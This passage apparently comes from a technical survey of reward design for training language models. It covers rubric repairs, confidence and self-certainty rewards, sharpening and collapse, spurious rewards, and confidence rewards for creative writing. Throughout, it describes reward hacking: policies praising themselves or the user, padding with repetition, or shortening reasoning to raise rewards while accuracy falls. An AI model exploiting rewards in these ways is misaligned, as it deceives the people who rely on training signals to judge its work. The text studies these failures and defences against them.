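Models trained on the repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models and five measures. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a competing method had a slightly higher win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an LLM judge (39.99% against 39.64%). After a correction for answer length, the model trained on the repaired rubrics led by 33.64% to 31.89%, which suggests that less of its gain came from longer answers than the competing method's did.

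Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can enter the rubric. The rubric would also keep missing any flaw that the judge misses. If the judge finds no flaw in letter C, no attack that uses a stiff letter will count as successful, and the rubric will keep giving stiff letters full marks.

### Changing the criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* hides random criteria at each training step, which keeps the policy from optimizing for a fixed set of criteria. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on medical and scientific benchmarks. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigned the scores using the benchmarks' own rubrics, which were not used in training.

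| Criteria hidden | Medicine, peak (%) | Medicine, steps 400–600 (%) | Science, peak (%) | Science, steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The peaks hardly differ, so hiding some of the criteria mainly slows the later decline without stopping it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with all the criteria and 16.4 points with half of them hidden. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a late score of 27.7%, slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

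Hiding criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding each group together raises that to 50%. This gave further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but nearly all the comparisons rest on single runs. The exception is a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, which scored 23.2% with no criteria hidden. With half the criteria hidden individually, it scored 26.2% on the first run and 23.1% on a second run with the same settings, so some of the reported gains may be due to chance.

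*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds new criteria to the rubric during training. A language model, o3-mini, makes eight pairwise comparisons between answers and turns the differences it finds into criteria. If a policy started ending its letters with self-praise, comparing one of them with a letter that had none could produce a criterion against self-praise.

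The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on general and expert prompts. It outperformed models trained with fixed human-written rubrics or with a judge's single overall score. The test rubrics contained none of the criteria that the method had added, so the model could not score higher by being graded on them. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the new criteria caught faults that the original rubrics had missed.

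### Criteria written against observed tricks

Most of these repairs come from medicine, science and general chat, but Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly on humanities, creative and emotional tasks in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They consider creative and empathetic writing especially open to reward hacking. In early runs, their model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, so they collected the answers with abnormally high rewards, looked for recurring patterns, and used them to write a defence rubric for later training.

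The defence rubric reduces the whole reward to zero if an answer praises the user's question in its opening sentence or praises itself. Letter B would therefore get nothing, whereas a weighted sum would only lower its score. Huang and colleagues report that the defence prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they give no separate figures for its effect. A fixed list also covers only tricks that someone has already noticed.

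The complete method used more than 10,000 rubrics and only about 5,000 training examples. It raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score on seven benchmarks from 65.29 to 70.50 and its creative writing score from 77.82 to 81.89. Standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect the human ratings collected in the study.

Training can weaken skills that the rubric omits. When a model was trained only on creative and empathetic tasks, its scores on two tests of following precise instructions fell by about 6 points each. Training only on instruction following lowered a score for emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. The training was therefore done in stages, with instruction following first and creative work afterwards.

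One of their rubrics describes a "plain narrative" style, with short sentences, understated emotion and no clichés. The researchers illustrate the style with the trained model's answer about the moment its narrator felt most alive. In that answer, shadows stretch "like fingers" across the snow and the narrator's body is "a symphony of ache". Both phrases are clichés, which the rubric forbids.

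## How can a model's own confidence be a reward, and why does it stop working?

A self-confidence reward is computed entirely from the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own tokens. The self-internalization gap used such probabilities only to monitor training. When they become the reward, the policy can raise its score just by assigning higher probability to what it writes. Most of the evidence on the effects of this reward comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can check whether the answers with higher probability are also correct.

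### Five measures of confidence

Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$ of an answer, and let $y_t$ be the token it sampled there. The answer has $T$ tokens, the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares four rewards built from these probabilities and a fifth based on counting answers.

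| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$, where $H(p_t) = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ |
| Raw probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_t\sum_v \log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$ |
| Majority agreement | 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 |

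Negative entropy and self-certainty both tend to rise as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens, but they can disagree. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.85 and the others have 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.59 and the self-certainty is 0.90. If two tokens have 0.49 each and the other two have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.79 and the self-certainty is 1.27. The model is more confident in the first case if we measure confidence by negative entropy, because it has one clear favourite, but more confident in the second if we use self-certainty, because it has nearly ruled out two tokens, even though it is evenly split between the others. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends heavily on tokens the model would almost never write.

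Average log-probability and raw probability both use only the tokens the model sampled, but they treat length differently. If each token in a 20-token note had a probability of 0.9, the note has a raw probability of 0.12. A 100-token letter with a probability of 0.95 per token has a raw probability of 0.006. The note therefore scores about 20 times higher on raw probability, but the letter scores higher on average log-probability (−0.05 against −0.11).

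In majority agreement, the model generates several solutions to a problem, and each solution that ends in the most common final answer earns a reward of 1, regardless of the probabilities the model assigned. If eight solutions end in 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 9, 15 and 20, the three that end in 12 earn the reward, even though they are fewer than half. The method doesn't work for condolence letters because they have no final answers to match.

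### The assumption behind all five

These rewards all assume that confident answers are more often correct. Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that models tend to be less confident on difficult problems. That can't justify the reward by itself, because GRPO compares only answers to the same problem, so a drop in confidence that affects all of them equally cancels out. For training to work, the more confident answers to a given question must be right more often than the less confident ones. Zhao and colleagues also cite an earlier finding of this kind, that self-certainty helps to select good answers from many candidates.

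A model's confidence correlates with its correctness, but Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that optimising confidence can increasingly detach the two. The correlation also varies within an answer. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that confidence in the last few tokens, where a maths solution usually states its result, tracked accuracy most closely, while confidence in the early tokens had little connection with it.

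### What the first experiments found

Three studies from 2025 made confidence look like a promising reward. In one, Zhao and colleagues introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model for self-certainty, a measure of its confidence in its own output. Intuitor improved mathematics scores almost as much as training with the correct solutions did, and it did better on programming, which neither method had trained on. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with Intuitor but fell to 8.5% after training with the maths solutions.

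A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on school-level word problems. Before training, it mostly produced repetitive text, so much of the gain probably came from learning to write coherent answers. A confidence reward can teach that without containing any information about arithmetic.

Prabhudesai and colleagues used negative token entropy as the reward in their method, RENT. They trained six instruction-tuned models on five benchmarks, in most cases using the test questions themselves without the answers. They also trained models with a reward for format alone, to check whether RENT had only taught the models to put their answers in the right format. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including those on AIME, a competition for strong school students.

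| Training reward | Average of five benchmarks (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 11.0 |
| Correct format only | 52.8 | 15.6 |
| Random 0 or 1 | 52.8 | 15.6 |
| Self-certainty | 55.5 | 20.0 |
| Majority agreement | 55.9 | 17.2 |
| Negative token entropy | 57.7 | 27.0 |

Rewarding confidence clearly improved results more than format alone did, but random rewards produced about a third of the gain that negative entropy did. Negative entropy's lead over majority agreement came from AIME, which has only 30 questions. Their averages on the other four benchmarks were level.

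In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly to lower the entropy of its answers to one question about wind pressure on a sail, without using a reinforcement learning algorithm. After ten steps, the model's score on MATH500 had risen from 53.0% to 78.8%, and its average over four maths tests had risen by 24.7 points.

The method used one unlabelled problem, but the researchers needed an answer key to choose it, because they were looking for a problem that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. (The key's answer for the sail problem was 12.8 miles per hour, though the correct value is about 12.7.) Results also depended heavily on chance. Average scores differed by up to a factor of two across 16 runs with identical settings.

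The gains were short-lived and depended on the starting model. Scores peaked at about step 10 and then fell, although the entropy kept dropping. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose only from 23.6% to 24.3%. A model that had already been through reinforcement learning got worse, from 44.1% to 39.1%.

### How repeated updates sharpen a model

In 2026, He and colleagues explained both the gains and the decline with one mechanism, which they call sharpening. Their derivation uses majority agreement and the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The reward $r$ is 1 for solutions that reach the most common answer and 0 for the rest. If that answer starts with total probability $p$, the optimum gives it

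$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each full update therefore multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.72 when $\beta = 1$. An answer with a probability of 40% has odds of 0.67, and one full update raises them to 1.81, a probability of 64%. If each later update starts from the model produced by the previous one, the second raises the probability to 83% and the third to 93%.

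This calculation doesn't depend on whether the favoured answer is correct. Accuracy on the problem rises from 40% to 93% if the favoured answer is right, but if it is wrong and the right answer began at 30%, accuracy falls to about 3%.

The compounding happens only if each update takes the current model as its new starting point. If a KL penalty of the same strength ties the policy to the original model throughout, the optimum stays at 64% however long training continues. A weak penalty, though, barely limits how confident the model can become. When He et al. tested a penalty, they used $\beta = 0.005$, which gives an odds factor of $e^{200}$. That is large enough to allow near-certainty even with a fixed starting point.

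They proved that repeated updates drive the favoured answer's probability to 1. Once the remaining probability is small, each update shrinks it by a roughly constant factor. The final policy keeps the starting model's relative preferences among solutions that reach the favoured answer and eliminates all other solutions. The theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every update makes some minimum progress.

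Real updates are much smaller than the full ones in the example. To measure them, He and colleagues trained on four maths problems separately, drawing 1,024 solutions each time. The most common answer appeared in 7% to 15% of the solutions at the first step, 18% to 40% at the tenth, and more than 98% at the fiftieth. The same answer remained the most common throughout each run, as the theorem assumes.

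Using the average log-probability as the reward sharpens a model in a similar way. A full update raises each answer's probability to the power $1 + 1/(\beta T)$ before renormalising. For answers of $T = 100$ tokens and $\beta = 0.01$, the exponent is 2, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. Human raters' preference for typical text produced an exponent of the same form, but that preference was a bias added to a judgement of quality, whereas here the log-probability is the whole reward.

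The argument is weaker for self-certainty because this reward doesn't always rise with an answer's probability. An improbable answer can also score high. He et al. acknowledge that this case needs a separate analysis, and their claim that all these rewards sharpen the starting model rests partly on experiments.

### Early gains, then collapse

In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on about 17,000 competition problems with majority agreement as the reward. On three competition tests, the model at first matched or beat a copy trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, which is reward hacking in the broad sense.

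He et al. varied four training settings for each of five rewards, and the model eventually got worse in nearly every combination. Drawing more solutions per problem made it collapse sooner. When the reward was agreement with the majority answer, runs with 32 solutions collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. A larger sample identifies the most common answer more reliably, so the updates push towards it more consistently. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. When the researchers combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

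Self-certainty was a partial exception. Within one pass, it stayed stable however many solutions the researchers drew, but it also brought little improvement.

To test whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, the researchers trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using the average log-probability as the reward. They then checked the answer it gave when it always chose its most probable next token. Training changed whether this answer was correct on only three problems, where two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that was already right or already wrong.

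### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

All these rewards favour confident text, but there are several ways to write confidently, and each formula makes a different one easy.

Using raw probability as the reward leads to short answers, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Leaving out a step of reasoning therefore almost always raises the reward. Averaging per token removes the advantage of shorter answers, and He and colleagues expect it to reduce the problem.

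But averaging lets a model raise its reward by repeating itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, the model can predict the next repetition almost perfectly, so the repeated tokens have hardly any entropy. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5 nats. Adding 300 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each lowers the average to 0.13 without changing the solution. In the experiments, rewarding either negative entropy or the average log-probability led to repetitive text.

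Self-certainty and majority agreement declined most slowly. Majority agreement depends only on final answers, so a policy can't increase it by manipulating individual tokens. He et al. suggest that self-certainty is less aggressive because it compares each prediction with a uniform distribution. This comparison may be less aggressive because, as in the four-token example, much of the score depends on how firmly the model rules out improbable tokens, which has little effect on the choice between plausible ones.

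### Confidence as a reward for writing code

The rewards ranked differently on programming problems. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on Intuitor, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 such problems. They compared GRPO with real program tests against four confidence rewards, including one based on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

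By step 100 of the main comparison, all four confidence rewards had shortened the model's answers from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. With real tests as the reward, answers still averaged about 5,300 tokens and accuracy on LiveCodeBench reached 15.4%. The table shows how longer runs with the confidence rewards ended.

| Reward | Best accuracy (%) | Accuracy at end of run (%) | Length at end of run (tokens) |
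|---|---|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | 16.6 (step 30) | 13.9 (step 160) | about 8,100 |
| Average log-probability | 15.1 (step 50) | 13.9 (step 170) | about 8,000 |
| Gap between top two tokens | 15.0 (step 40) | 13.3 (step 150) | about 8,180 |
| Self-certainty | 15.2 (step 50) | 9.3 (step 200) | about 600 |

Self-certainty, one of the slowest rewards to decline in the maths experiments, fell furthest here. The other three rewards ended with answers close to the 8,192-token limit when the runs drew 16 solutions per problem, but under 1,400 tokens when they drew 8 or 12. A short answer can lower average uncertainty by leaving out the difficult reasoning, and a long, repetitive one can lower it by diluting that reasoning.

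Jin and colleagues don't explain why self-certainty did so badly. One possible explanation is the starting model, which had already learned to reason at length. Shortening its answers could therefore hurt its performance more than it would hurt that of the base model in the maths experiments.

They also tested the central assumption directly by comparing the confidence of correct and incorrect programs. Training on self-certainty raised both, but left a smaller gap between them than training with real tests did. The reward had therefore become worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

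Confidence could still be useful as a warm-up before training with real tests. After 50 steps of self-certainty and 40 steps with tests, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as the 15.4% from tests alone. The warm-up could therefore save some test cases, but it didn't produce a better model. When the tests started after 105 steps of self-certainty, the model reached only 12.0%, so continuing this warm-up too long did lasting damage. With negative entropy, starting the tests late lowered the result only slightly (14.8% against 15.1%).

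A larger model did much better. On one set of LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen3-4B reached 41.5% when trained with self-certainty as the reward and 34.6% when trained with real tests, and the lead lasted to the end of the 105-step run. On a set of newer problems, the two were nearly level at 26.3% and 26.5%. So a confidence reward can sometimes beat one based on real tests for a while. In the maths experiments, however, Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version, so larger models aren't always safer.

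Jin and colleagues also tried a random reward on the 1.5-billion-parameter model while allowing longer answers. The model scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench with the random reward, compared with 14.5% with the best of the four confidence rewards. The random reward also beat all four on AIME 2024.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Surprisingly, training with random rewards had already improved a model's score in mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correctness reward with progressively worse ones. The table shows how much each raised the score on MATH500.

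| Answers that earned the reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the starting model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Answers containing a box for the final result | 13.8 |

The random reward contains no information about the answers, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain that the true reward did. Llama and OLMo models, however, usually stayed level or got worse under random and incorrect rewards. Even for Qwen, the gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data. The weaker rewards changed scores there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

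Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math models learned before reinforcement learning. They often reason by writing Python code, although they can't run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training with the poor rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. That shift can't be the whole explanation, because if each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, going from 65% to 90% would have raised overall accuracy by about 8 points, and even going to 100% would have raised it by only 11.5.

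A random reward can favour some habits over others because of clipping, according to a February 2026 revision of the paper by Shao and colleagues. Clipping is a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is a 20% change. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise only to 1, an increase of 11%, so it never reaches the upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches it at 0.12. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off some of the upward pushes on improbable tokens. On balance, the model's existing habits can grow stronger, which resembles the effect of a confidence reward.

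Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, describes the debate as open and gives two rival accounts. One is that the model had already seen the test problems during training. When given 60% of the text of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this account and proposes that poor rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

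Under the other account, the gains come from the strength of the starting model, because the clipping effect is too small to teach anything and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt can apparently bring out a skill the model already has, and random updates can then make that skill easier to use.

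Whichever account is right, an improvement on a Qwen maths model is weak evidence that confidence was a good guide to correctness. Researchers need to compare the confidence reward with a random one, as Prabhudesai and colleagues did, ideally on several model families. Zhao and colleagues also reported gains for Intuitor on Llama and OLMo, and the Qwen models' peculiarities can't explain those gains.

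### When training stays small

He et al. found that rewarding majority agreement did not cause collapse when the training set was small. They trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. They confirmed the pattern with three random seeds for the sets of 32, 128 and 512 problems.

They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only on those problems. With 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was just 0.057 after 600 steps, and with 512 it was about twice that. Both values are small, so they don't explain on their own why one run collapsed. A simpler explanation is that in GRPO, once all the solutions to a problem agree, their advantages are zero and the problem stops affecting the model. This happens soon with a small set, while a large one keeps supplying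 problems on which solutions still disagree.

Small sets suit test-time training, in which a model practises on the very questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. Training on the 40 problems of a 2023 competition, with majority agreement as the reward, improved scores on those problems and on AIME 2024, with no collapse. When Jin and colleagues trained on 279 programming problems with their four confidence rewards, performance still declined, though more slowly. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy fell from 16% to 10%. These rewards differ slightly between almost any two answers, so the updates continue even when the answers agree, unlike with majority agreement. Neither study tested whether this explains the different results.

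Test-time training can also do better than the sharpening theorem seems to allow. If the most common answer to each problem never changed, the trained model could at best match the starting model's majority vote. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 1,024 solutions per problem was right 50.8% of the time. After training on majority agreement, single solutions were right 68.1% of the time. The most common answer must have changed on several problems, probably because practising one problem also changed how the model solved others. The model may also have remembered some of the questions, since they predate AIME 2025.

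Training a model to favour its own most common answers can improve its performance on unseen problems even when those answers are wrong. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always incorrect. Training on them reinforced the wrong answers, yet scores on AIME 2024 and the 2023 competition rose. In a smaller test, they trained the model on each of six problems separately, and each time it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

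He and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence can be reliable on one problem and misleading on another. But the result resembles the gain that Shao and colleagues got by rewarding wrong labels. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would show how much of the improvement depended on confidence. The defence also has limits outside the Qwen family, since test-time training with majority agreement usually failed to help when Shao and colleagues tried it on Llama and OLMo models.

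The time a model takes to collapse in a short training run may help developers choose a starting model. He et al. define the model collapse step as the point at which the majority reward agrees with the true reward on fewer than 1% of solutions. Across seven models, it ranged from 14 to 195 steps, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. Measuring the collapse step for all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion to train them fully.

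This test requires an answer key, although they describe it as not needing one, because their definition finds the step by comparing the reward with the true answers. A measure that detected collapse from the outputs alone, such as by a sudden drop in entropy or length, would avoid this, but it would have to distinguish a model that has become wrongly certain from one that has learned the problems.

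## What happens when confidence is rewarded in writing and other open-ended tasks?

On a mathematics problem, a confidence reward can help because a capable model's most probable answer is often the right one. Anna's condolence letter has no right answer. The sentences a model rates most probable are the ones people most often write in such letters, so the reward should favour letter D, with its stock phrases, over letter A, which mentions the teacups. Experiments on writing partly support this prediction, but plain confidence rewards have also raised most of the benchmark scores that researchers checked.

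### How predictable is good fiction?

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared 28 models with published authors. The stories came from *The New Yorker* and from a collection of workshop stories by skilled writers. For each sentence of a story, a model wrote its own continuation of all the preceding text, with exactly as many tokens as the author's sentence. The same model then calculated how surprising each version was.

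A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, and a text's surprisal is the average over its tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.05 has 3.0. The average log-probability reward is the text's surprisal with the sign reversed, so training on it pushes surprisal down.

For the median sentence, the author's version was 2.03 to 3.90 times as surprising as the model's, depending on the model. Sui summarises this as models writing with two to four times lower entropy, but much of the gap arises because each model scored its own text. Suppose a model writes "roses" 80% of the time and "lilies" 20%, while human authors do the reverse. Both are equally varied, with an entropy of 0.50 nats. Yet under the model's probabilities, the average surprise is 0.50 nats for its own choices and 1.33 nats for the human authors'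 choices, a ratio of 2.7.

Sui checked for this by having a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, score the authors' sentences and those of four other models. The ratio shrank to between 1.02 and 1.16, so the authors' sentences were still more surprising than every model's, but only slightly.

Another measure held up better. It asks how much the preceding story $T_1$ helps to predict the $n$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ of the next sentence:

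$$\mathrm{PMI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(t_i \mid T_1, t_{<i}) - \log P(t_i \mid t_{<i})\big]$$

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, and $t_{<i}$ is the part of the sentence before token $i$. A high value means that the sentence follows predictably from the story so far. Under the separate scorer, the median was 1.31 nats per token for the *New Yorker* authors and between 1.73 and 1.93 for the four models. This gap is also much smaller than when the models scored themselves, but it is still substantial. In a comparison of eight instruction-tuned models that scored their own text, the gap was about 25% wider for creative writing than for news or student essays.

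Instruction tuning usually widened the difference in surprisal. For Gemma-3-4B, the ratio of the author's surprisal to the model's rose from 2.21 in the base version to 3.90 in the instruction-tuned one. The ratio barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

The evidence that more surprising text is better is weak. Sui scored the passages with a reward model fitted to expert preferences. The average rank correlation between surprisal and quality was 0.11 for the models' continuations and 0.07 for the human-written ones. These correlations were significant in 77% and 56% of model-dataset combinations, respectively, so the link is fairly consistent, but a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ranks. The paper describes the correlation as strong in its conclusion and, more accurately, as modest in its appendix.

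For a confidence reward, the sign of the correlation between confidence and quality matters more than its size. Average log-probability is surprisal with the sign reversed, and its correlation with quality is −0.11 in the models' own text. Rewarding it would therefore slightly favor worse writing. However, this correlation pools passages from different stories, while GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, where the relationship could differ.

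Rewarding surprise instead would not help either, because random words are more surprising than any story. In about a third of the combinations, quality peaked at a high but not extreme level of surprisal, roughly 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for the models' text. That curve explained less than one percentage point more of the variance than a straight line.

### Why the likeliest word wins

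In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested confidence rewards on writing and called the expected failure "triviality bias". They fine-tuned a general model, $\pi_b$, on good writing to get a specialist, $\pi_s$. The plain confidence reward for a token $y$ after the text $s$ is $\log \pi_s(y \mid s)$, averaged over the whole answer. A frozen copy of the specialist computes this reward, so the policy can't raise it just by becoming more confident in its own output and must write text to which the frozen copy assigns high probability.

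Their proof that this leads to trivial text considers a single step. If the policy chooses token $v$ with probability $\pi(v \mid s)$, its expected reward is

$$\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s)\,\log \pi_s(v \mid s)$$

This is a weighted average of fixed numbers, so it reaches its maximum only when all the weight is on the largest one. The best policy therefore always outputs the specialist's most likely token.

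Suppose an unfinished letter ends with "I will always remember his", and the specialist gives "kindness" a probability of 0.70 as the next word, "smile" 0.20, and "teacups" and "legacy" 0.05 each. A policy that chooses words in these proportions gets an average reward of −0.87, while one that always writes "kindness" gets −0.36. The proof leaves out the KL penalty, which the researchers used with a small weight of 0.001, and real training stops long before the optimum. The proof therefore shows which way the reward pushes the policy but doesn't predict the result of a training run.

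Their correction adds a second term, which rewards words that became more probable when the general model learned from good writing:

$$r(y \mid s) = \log \pi_s(y \mid s) + k\,\big(1-\pi_s(y \mid s)\big)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s(y \mid s)}{\pi_b(y \mid s)}$$

The constant $k$ sets the strength of the correction, and the factor with the exponent $\lambda$ switches the correction off for words that are already almost certain. They used $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$, and added 0.00001 to both probabilities in the ratio so that the ratio would not become extreme. The table applies the formula to the example, with invented probabilities for the general model.

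| Next word | Specialist | General model | Plain reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kindness | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| smile | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −0.28 |
| legacy | 0.05 | 0.095 | −3.00 | −4.73 |
| teacups | 0.05 | 0.005 | −3.00 | 3.23 |

"Teacups" goes from joint last to first because fine-tuning made it ten times as probable. "Legacy" is just as rare but falls further, because fine-tuning made it less probable.

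With the correction, the best policy always writes "teacups" instead. Both models stay frozen, so the corrected reward is still one fixed number per word, and the same proof applies. Wang and colleagues argue separately that the correction favours diversity, but their argument concerns how much token probabilities vary within one text, not how much several texts differ. It also replaces the logarithm of the ratio with the logarithm's absolute value, although the logarithm is negative for words such as "legacy".

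The new term also depends on the quality of the fine-tuning data. If those texts overuse a name or phrase, the specialist will assign it a higher probability than the general model does, and the new term will reward its use.

### Plain confidence still raised most scores

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of 20,000 writing samples, then ran GRPO on prompts from the other half. They also applied both rewards to two existing writing models, DeepWriter-8B and LongWriter-8B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored the results on nine measures. The table shows three of them. One is a text generation test that includes continuing stories, and the other two are subject areas of WritingBench.

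| Model and reward | Text generation | Literature and arts | Politics and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned only | 85.8 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Plain confidence | 84.7 | 64.6 | 70.1 |
| Corrected | 86.4 | 67.8 | 70.8 |
| DeepWriter-8B, before training | 85.7 | 70.6 | 69.8 |
| Plain confidence | 86.9 | 69.6 | 73.9 |
| Corrected | 86.2 | 74.2 | 74.8 |
| LongWriter-8B, before training | 82.9 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
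| Plain confidence | 84.2 | 56.7 | 60.2 |
| Corrected | 84.5 | 57.1 | 61.1 |

Rewarding plain confidence raised eight of Qwen's nine scores, with an average gain of 1.9 points across all nine, and the correction added another 1.6. These scores should have fallen if confidence simply made writing trite. Across the three models, only two of 27 scores fell under plain confidence. Both were on the more creative measures, text generation for Qwen and literature for DeepWriter, which fits the idea of triviality bias. But each fell by only about one point, and LongWriter improved on both measures.

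The gains probably arise partly because sharpening removes mistakes as well as surprises. A long text gives a model thousands of chances to sample a bad token, and a policy that samples fewer of them will write more coherently. The judges also scored each text separately, so their scores couldn't reflect whether the model wrote nearly the same letter for everyone. And if the judges favor familiar prose, as people do, part of the gain could come from that bias.

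The ablations support the first explanation. When Wang and colleagues removed the confidence term and kept only the correction, Qwen's text generation score dropped to 72.0, below the 76.3 it scored before any fine-tuning, and its literature score dropped to 60.1. Some pull towards probable text seems necessary to keep the writing coherent.

The method also uses some outside help. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight answers and added the dataset's own text as a ninth. They argue that this reference raises the group's average reward, so trivial answers compare badly with it. Under the plain confidence reward, the reference could instead lower the average, because a model usually assigns lower probability to text it didn't write than to its own. Removing the reference lowered the corrected method's score by 0.7 points on average. The plain-confidence runs also included the reference,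 so they don't show what confidence would achieve alone. There is also no comparison run with random rewards.

### Did the correction protect variety?

The evidence on diversity is much weaker than the evidence on scores. Wang and colleagues tracked the entropy of the policy's token predictions during training on both writing and mathematics. Entropy fell steadily under the plain confidence reward. It fell more slowly under the corrected reward and stayed higher throughout. They show these results only as curves and don't report the values. Token entropy, like a count of different words, is also a poor measure of how much texts differ from each other. They did not measure how much several answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, plot or style.

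The paper's selected sample texts show the same pattern. In these examples, the plain confidence reward led to longer essays with more repetitive phrasing, while the corrected reward led to more varied expression and higher scores from the judges.

The researchers also tested whether the corrected reward gives good sentences higher scores. Three language-model judges read 10,000 texts and picked at least five outstanding sentences from each. These sentences scored slightly lower than ordinary ones under plain confidence (−1.11 against −1.08) but higher under the corrected reward (−0.80 against −0.93). When the researchers took the same number of top-scoring sentences from each text, these included 20.7% of the judges' picks under plain confidence and 35.8% under the corrected reward. If judges pick five sentences from a text of 25, random selection would match 20% of their picks, so plain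 confidence may have been close to chance.

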